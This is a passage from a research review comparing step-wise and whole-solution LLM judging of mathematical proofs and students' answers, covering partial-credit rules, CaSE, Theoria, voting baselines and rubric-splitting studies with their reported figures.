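The two rules led to very different marks for one exam answer in RealMath-Eval, Mao and colleagues' set of real students' work. A student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove things about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x, and used the wrong function from then on. Gemini 3 Pro found the mistake, explicitly applied error carried forward and gave 11 out of 14. The expert gave 2, because the expert's scheme treated the error as invalidating the later proofs. The wrong function had the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval, so part of the later work still reached the expected value. A high mark might have been reasonable under a scheme that allowed follow-through.

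Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro and the expert differed by two marks or more. They attributed 26 to disagreements over how severely to penalize an error, 20 to logical rigour and 18 to matters such as skipped steps. No category covers missed dependencies, so the counts don't measure how often Gemini missed one.

Changing the prompt didn't help. One version asked the judge to continue unclear reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring, which is broader than error carried forward. The share of answers whose scores were off by two or more marks rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. Adding a separate checking phase raised it to 34.8%. Even when shown two marked answers to the same problem, the best two judges matched the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time. This suggests that unfamiliar standards weren't the whole problem, though two examples may be too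 few to convey a standard.

Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, used a rule for the reverse case, where wrong working leads to a right answer. Their human markers credited a final number only if sound reasoning supported it, and gave zero when a model had forced the right value out of flawed steps. The $620 in version B would therefore earn nothing, while the $540 in version A can earn a mark under error carried forward, because both rules credit the working rather than the final number.

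The study covered university problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Judges from late 2025 over-marked much less than earlier ones and were reliable on fully correct handwritten solutions, but still had trouble giving partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning. In an early round, judges without a marking scheme were so unreliable that the researchers dropped that condition. They also stopped asking judges to mark three solutions at once, because the first could set the standard for the others.

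### Different standards or missed dependencies

A judge can give the wrong mark because it missed a dependency, or because it recognized the dependency but applied a different rule. In the most detailed cases here, the judge often identified the error but was too lenient about its consequences. Those cases were chosen for their large disagreements, so they don't show which cause is more common overall.

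Some of Ma and colleagues' results show how much the marking standard alone affects grading when the dependencies between a proof's steps stay the same. When the same model wrote new marking schemes from the same instructions, with the judge and proofs unchanged, the share of grades within one mark of the experts' fell from 76.5% to 70.0%. Separately, telling o3 to follow the original scheme strictly lowered its grades by about 0.3 marks on average.

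Experts differ as well, and by more on olympiad proofs than on school exams.

| Work | Measure | Two experts | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs with planted errors | Same grade | 58% | 41% |
| Model-written competition proofs | Within one mark | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Students' exam answers | Same mark | 82% | 38% |

The first judge figure is for single verdicts, and the second is for ProofGrader's median of five. Judges do worse than the experts in every row, so ordinary disagreement between markers can't explain all of the judges' errors. But a judge that differs from one expert by one mark on an olympiad proof may be no further from the correct mark than a second expert would be.

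For now, people still check the grades when the result matters. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the MathArena project graded models on USAMO 2026.

It used a panel of models, and its staff then reviewed every solution by hand because known biases of model judges could distort the comparison. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that competition. When solvers are that strong, partial credit has little effect on their olympiad scores, but it matters more for students' work and harder mathematics.

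A fairer test would separate the two causes. The judge could report, for each item, whether the work is valid given what came before and which earlier items it uses. Software could then apply the examiner's chosen marking rule, much as Mukherjee and colleagues' program assigns the "inherited" label. Version A would get 4 marks under error carried forward and 1 under a cascading deduction, both calculated from the same report.

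## Direct comparisons of step-wise and overall judging

A judge that reports on every step gives an examiner more information than one that gives a single grade, but it usually costs more to run. Researchers can test whether its verdicts are also better by having the same model judge the same solutions both ways, but few studies hold everything else equal. The step-wise judge often gets more calls to the model, and some step-wise systems decline to answer in difficult cases, which makes their remaining verdicts look more accurate.

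### Hiding the later steps

In causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), Do and colleagues hide the later steps from the model judging each step. In the comparison condition, the same model read the whole solution and the researchers sampled its verdicts eight times, so the number of calls differed between the conditions. Both conditions produced a verdict on every step, so the experiment compares judging steps with and without the later steps visible, rather than step scores with an overall grade.

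The judges assessed the solutions in MRa-GSM8K and in MRa-MATH, a similar set of 100 solutions to competition problems. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Judge and test set | Correctness accuracy: whole solution | Correctness accuracy: earlier steps only | Coherence F1: whole solution | Coherence F1: earlier steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MRa-GSM8K | 0.722 | 0.929 | 0.763 | 0.762 |
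| Qwen2.5-72B, MRa-GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.929 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o, MRa-GSM8K | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MRa-MATH | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.700 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MRa-MATH | 0.804 | 0.931 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| GPT-4o, MRa-MATH | 0.821 | 0.922 | 0.695 | 0.696 |

The large gains in correctness may not be real. Accuracy and F1 together limit how common the rarer label can be. For Qwen2.5-72B on MRa-GSM8K, the whole-solution scores (accuracy of 0.747 and F1 of 0.719) are possible only if the rarer label covers between 22% and 47% of the steps, while the CaSE scores (0.929 and 0.788) require between 6% and 13%. If F1 was computed over all the steps together, as is normal, the two sets of scores can't be based on the same labels. One possible cause is how steps after the first error were labeled, since marking all of them wrong would make wrong steps much more common. GPT-4o's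 scores on MRa-GSM8K don't have this problem, and its gain was only 2.4 points.

Coherence is more relevant to dependencies because it concerns whether a step follows logically from the steps before it. For the four strongest judges, F1 on coherence rose by less than one point on average across the two sets. This makes sense because both views include every premise of the step, but neither marks them as premises. A judge can therefore get better at spotting wrong steps without getting better at following dependencies. Small judges gained more. Phi-3.5-mini's coherence F1 rose from 0.498 to 0.611 on MRa-GSM8K and from 0.471 to 0.623 on MRa-MATH.

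### Longer responses

The case for separate verdicts seems strongest when a response has many parts that can be checked individually. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested this on GSM8K and on CoQA, a set of conversations in which a model answers successive questions about a passage. They applied each scoring method both to the whole response and to each step, given the earlier steps.

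The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong response a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a response as wrong, so a judge can't improve it just by becoming stricter.

| Scoring method | CoQA: overall | CoQA: step-wise | GSM8K: overall | GSM8K: step-wise |
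|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, from the model's own word probabilities | 0.523 | 0.849 | 0.649 | 0.395 |
| Llama 11B, trained to score | 0.689 | 0.952 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| Llama 11B, prompted | 0.522 | 0.613 | 0.586 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.880 | 0.670 |

On CoQA, step-wise scoring outperformed overall scoring with every method. The conversations averaged 13.5 answers, and although 81.2% of individual answers were right, only 16.1% of conversations were right throughout. An overall score has to separate these from conversations that may contain only one wrong answer. Many answers also come straight from the passage, so a judge can check them without following a long argument.

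Results were mixed on GSM8K, where solutions averaged only 5.1 steps. GPT-4.1-mini did much better scoring the whole solution than scoring each step, perhaps because it could solve a short problem itself and compare the results. Self-certainty fell below chance when applied to steps. Mavi and colleagues think this is because the solver called a calculator after each formula, which changed the text that the probabilities describe.

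In the study's 60 GSM8K cases where flawed reasoning reached a right answer, step-wise scoring raised the share of flawed cases that the trained Llama judge caught from 36.7% to 60%, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's share from 50% to 30%. These detection rates have no matching false-alarm rates, so some of the differences may come from how strict each judge was.

The trained judge's high step-wise scores don't show that it can recognize errors inherited from earlier answers. During training, the researchers replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, so the judge learned to find new mistakes but had no examples of an answer that was wrong because of an earlier one.

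Length can also hurt step-wise scoring. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained process and outcome reward models on the same underlying models and compared them in mathematics and then across 14 subjects. Each kind had two versions, one that only outputs a score and one that writes a critique first. In mathematics, with human step labels, the score-only process model beat the score-only outcome model, as earlier studies had found. Across the 14 subjects, these two were about equal, and the outcome model that writes critiques gave the most consistent gains.

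The outcome model reads all the steps and can discuss them in its critique, but it gives a single verdict at the end, so it can take a later correction into account. The process model that writes critiques stops at the first step it rejects and fails the solution, even if a later step fixes the mistake.

Training data explain part of the result. The step labels for the 14 subjects came from a language model and contained mistakes. Lee, Lee and colleagues also kept a step-wise critique for training only if every verdict up to the first error matched the labels. If each verdict matched independently 95% of the time, 77% of critiques of five steps would pass this filter, but only 36% of critiques of 20 steps. The comparison used the same underlying model and procedure for both judges, but the process model had 94,156 training critiques, mostly of shorter solutions, while the outcome model had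 171,780.

Agent records show another effect of stopping early. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* had GPT-4o read the failed runs in Who&When either all at once or one step at a time until it found an error. On the shorter, algorithm-generated records, when GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task, reading step by step found the decisive step in 25.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for reading all at once. But it identified the responsible agent in only 35.2% of cases, compared with 54.3% for reading all at once. A judge that stops at the first suspicious step misses any later evidence that another agent was to blame.

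On the longer, hand-crafted records, a single reading and step-by-step reading each found the exact step of the error less than 10% of the time, and step-by-step reading used about five times as many tokens. The single reading came within five steps of the error in 43.1% of these records, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step reading. A combined method used the single reading to pick an agent and then checked only that agent's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of the records but used nearly nine times as many tokens as the single reading.

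### Systems that can decline to answer

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) built a system that either certifies an answer or declines it. A model rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Each change between states must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges then check whether the justification accounts for the whole change. As in premise-based checking, this is meant to expose hidden assumptions. For example, if a solution divides by x, an earlier state must already include the fact that x isn't zero.

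The main test used 185 questions from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The solver, which could search the web, got 155 of them right. For comparison, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each gave every answer one overall confidence score. Saldivar and Slivinski also ran Opus again with instructions to abstain unless it was highly confident.

| Method | Answers certified | Right | Wrong | Precision |
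|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91.4% |
| Opus, 105 highest scores | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 105 highest scores | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93.3% |
| Opus, told it may abstain | 148 | 134 | 14 | 90.5% |

Precision is the share of certified answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. At equal coverage, the overall judges were at least as precise as Theoria, though the small differences could easily be due to chance. The overall judges also needed only one verdict per answer, while Theoria checks every change of state separately.

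The abstaining judge passed 14 wrong answers and Theoria passed 9, a difference Saldivar and Slivinski emphasize, but the judge also passed 38 more right answers than Theoria. Theoria passed fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered fewer questions, which a user could also achieve by raising the threshold on an overall score.

They argue that the two approaches complement each other because they make different mistakes. Theoria shared only two errors with Opus and four with GPT-5.5. However, the two overall judges also shared only four errors with each other, so the low overlap may come from using different judges, whatever their structure. In the equal-coverage test, 74 of the 77 answers certified by both Theoria and Opus were right.

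A test with planted errors gave stronger evidence for step-wise judging. GPT-5.5 judged 95 flawed proofs both ways, with web search available each time. The step-wise judge caught 94.7% of them and the overall judge caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where the step-wise judge caught 29 of 32 and the overall judge caught 20. The step-wise judge also caught all 20 invented citations, while the overall judge caught 18. Each caught 41 of the other 43 proofs, which contained arithmetic errors, circular reasoning or misapplied theorems.

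This fits the researchers' prediction that stating every change would help mainly with hidden premises and citations. But the overall judge already caught 95% of the remaining errors, so structure could add little there. Both conditions used the same model but different amounts of computation. Repeated runs of the overall judge, combined under Barkallah and colleagues' any-objection rule, might have closed part of the gap. Detection rates also don't show whether one judge rejects more sound proofs than the other, although neither did in a smaller test that included six sound proofs.

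### Spending the same amount on voting

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), a group that included both of Theoria's creators, ran Theoria on smaller open models. On 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each attempted three times, the solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. The system certified only 35% of the attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. The gain in accuracy comes from choosing which answers to keep, not from solving more problems.

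A simpler way to choose which problems to answer is to solve each one several times and answer only when the attempts agree. Checking one problem with Theoria produced about as much text as eight and a half attempts at solving it, so Gupta and colleagues sampled eight attempts and accepted an answer only if all eight gave it. This rule also covered 35% of the problems, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Theoria scored 4.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it could be considerably better than voting or somewhat worse. Voting achieved most of the 31-point gain without examining any steps.

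The match covered only output tokens. Theoria also uses many more input tokens, and matching total tokens would allow voting 19 attempts. With 30 attempts and a rule that ignored attempts without an answer, voting reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage, using about 1.6 times as many total tokens as Theoria.

Many of Theoria's declines came from processing failures rather than judgments about the reasoning. In a separate diagnostic run, the system finished processing 88 problems, but for 52 of them it failed to write a valid list of states and never called a judge. The 2025 AIME results are even harder to interpret because 69 of the 90 attempts ended in a software failure, while 2 ended in a recorded decline and 19 in a certified answer. Precision rose by 46 points. The judges may have contributed to that gain, but much of the selection depended on which attempts finished, and problems that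 are easier to solve may also be easier to process.

The certified reasoning was less reliable than the certified answers. An outside model without the answer key accepted only 67.6% of the 105 certified arguments on GPQA, and 25 of the arguments it rejected led to the right answer. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since no person checked them and the model was given an abridged version of each argument. Still, anyone who uses step-wise checking to get a trustworthy argument would want to know how many of the rejections are correct.

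Gupta and colleagues didn't test a single overall judge on the same budget, so their study can't establish whether step-wise judging works better than overall judging for a given budget. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a different method, OSVerify, which divides the work between a proposer and a validator that can be trained on solutions paired with specific errors. OSVerify did better than voting among repeated judgments at every token budget tested.

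With GPT-OSS-120B and thresholds that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of the invalid solutions from Hard2Verify, compared with 69.2% for a vote among 16 judgments and 54.4% for a single judgment. The set has only 37 valid solutions, so the threshold allowed only one of them to be rejected and could shift if a few verdicts changed. The result suggests that investigating particular objections can be a better use of computation than repeating the same general question, but it isn't a test of scoring every step.

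### One question or several

Rubrics raise the same issue as multi-step solutions, since a judge can assess all the items in one reply or answer a separate question about each. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two approaches using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on material that included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and conversations. The wording of each item was the same in both conditions, and the judges had to give a verdict on every item, so the share of cases answered was almost identical.

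| Judge | Cost, items judged together | Cost, items judged singly | Accuracy gain from judging together | The same without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | +1.5 points | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | +1.4 points | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | +0.3 points | +1.2 |

When the essays are excluded, all three differences could be due to chance. Judging items one at a time took nearly five times as many requests but cost at most 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost was for the text that the judge writes about each item with either method. On the chemistry answers, which are the most similar to worked solutions, the differences ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points, and all of them could be due to chance.

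Although the two arrangements were similarly accurate on average, Luna changed its verdict on 24.3% of the items when the arrangement changed. Much of that was ordinary inconsistency, since repeating the whole-rubric requests on a sample of the submissions changed 13.8% of verdicts. A student could therefore get a different mark under a different arrangement.

Rao and Callison-Burch showed the judge the complete submission in both conditions, so their study tests the effect of splitting the questions. Writing more specific questions may matter more than asking them separately. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) compared coarse and fine-grained criteria for judging translations of mathematics into formal language. The fine-grained criteria gave the best pairwise agreement with people in 17 of 20 comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch used equally specific criteria in both conditions, which may be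 why they found so little difference.

Adding stages to a judge doesn't reliably help either. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used five models to compare ways of grading competition mathematics. Letting a judge reason freely before giving a mark often made its marks less consistent and had no significant effect on how well they matched human marks. Giving that reasoning a fixed structure often improved the match, especially for models trained to reason.

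Three popular multi-stage pipelines did worse than simpler methods: G-Eval, where the model writes evaluation steps and then follows them; Chain-of-Verification, where it writes and answers its own checking questions; and Debate, where models argue about the grade. The most consistent method was a single prompt to compare the solution with a reference answer. It ranked in the top three for all five models and had the highest correlation with human marks for three of them. More calls to a model therefore don't make up for a missing reference. These pipelines break up the judge's work without necessarily scoring each step of the solution, so their poor results are weak evidence about step-wise scoring itself.

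The best method may still vary from problem to problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading methods and found that, with hindsight, the best one for a given problem differed from the best fixed choice in 76% of cases. This is weak evidence for switching methods, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 were equally good and differed only by chance. Stronger evidence is that a small model, trained to choose a method based on the problem and its reference answer, reduced the squared error in the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed method.

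### Choosing between them

The choice between step-wise and overall judging depends first on what the user will do with the verdict. A teacher giving feedback or an engineer repairing a failed agent needs step-wise verdicts to find the error. For choosing among finished answers, an overall judge or a vote is a sensible default, and step-wise checking should replace it only if it performs better with the same compute and coverage. The exception is arguments that may rest on unstated premises, where structured checking has shown its clearest advantage.

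The effect of length depends on how the response is structured. A long conversation with separately checkable answers suits step-wise scoring, but a long solution that corrects its earlier mistakes needs either an overall verdict or a step-wise method that allows for corrections. A weak judge may benefit from seeing less text at once, but it may be unable to produce the elaborate formats that some methods require. With a strong judge and a short problem, one careful reading against a reference solution is a good starting point.

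The choice can then depend on how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The results on the 185 expert-level questions give these totals, not counting computation.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 5 | Total if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 155 | 30 | 125 | 5 | −445 |
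| Opus, told it may abstain | 134 | 14 | 120 | 64 | −146 |
| Opus, 105 highest scores | 97 | 8 | 89 | 57 | −63 |
| Theoria | 96 | 9 | 87 | 51 | −84 |
| Theoria and Opus's top 105 agree | 74 | 3 | 71 | 59 | 14 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, any checking that withholds answers results in a loss. At c = 5, the abstaining overall judge does best, and at c = 20, only the rule that requires agreement gives a gain. At the higher penalties, one or two different errors would change these totals considerably, so a user with a real application would need to measure them on more cases. False alarms would also need their own penalty if declining an answer meant sending it to an expert or marking down a student who was right.
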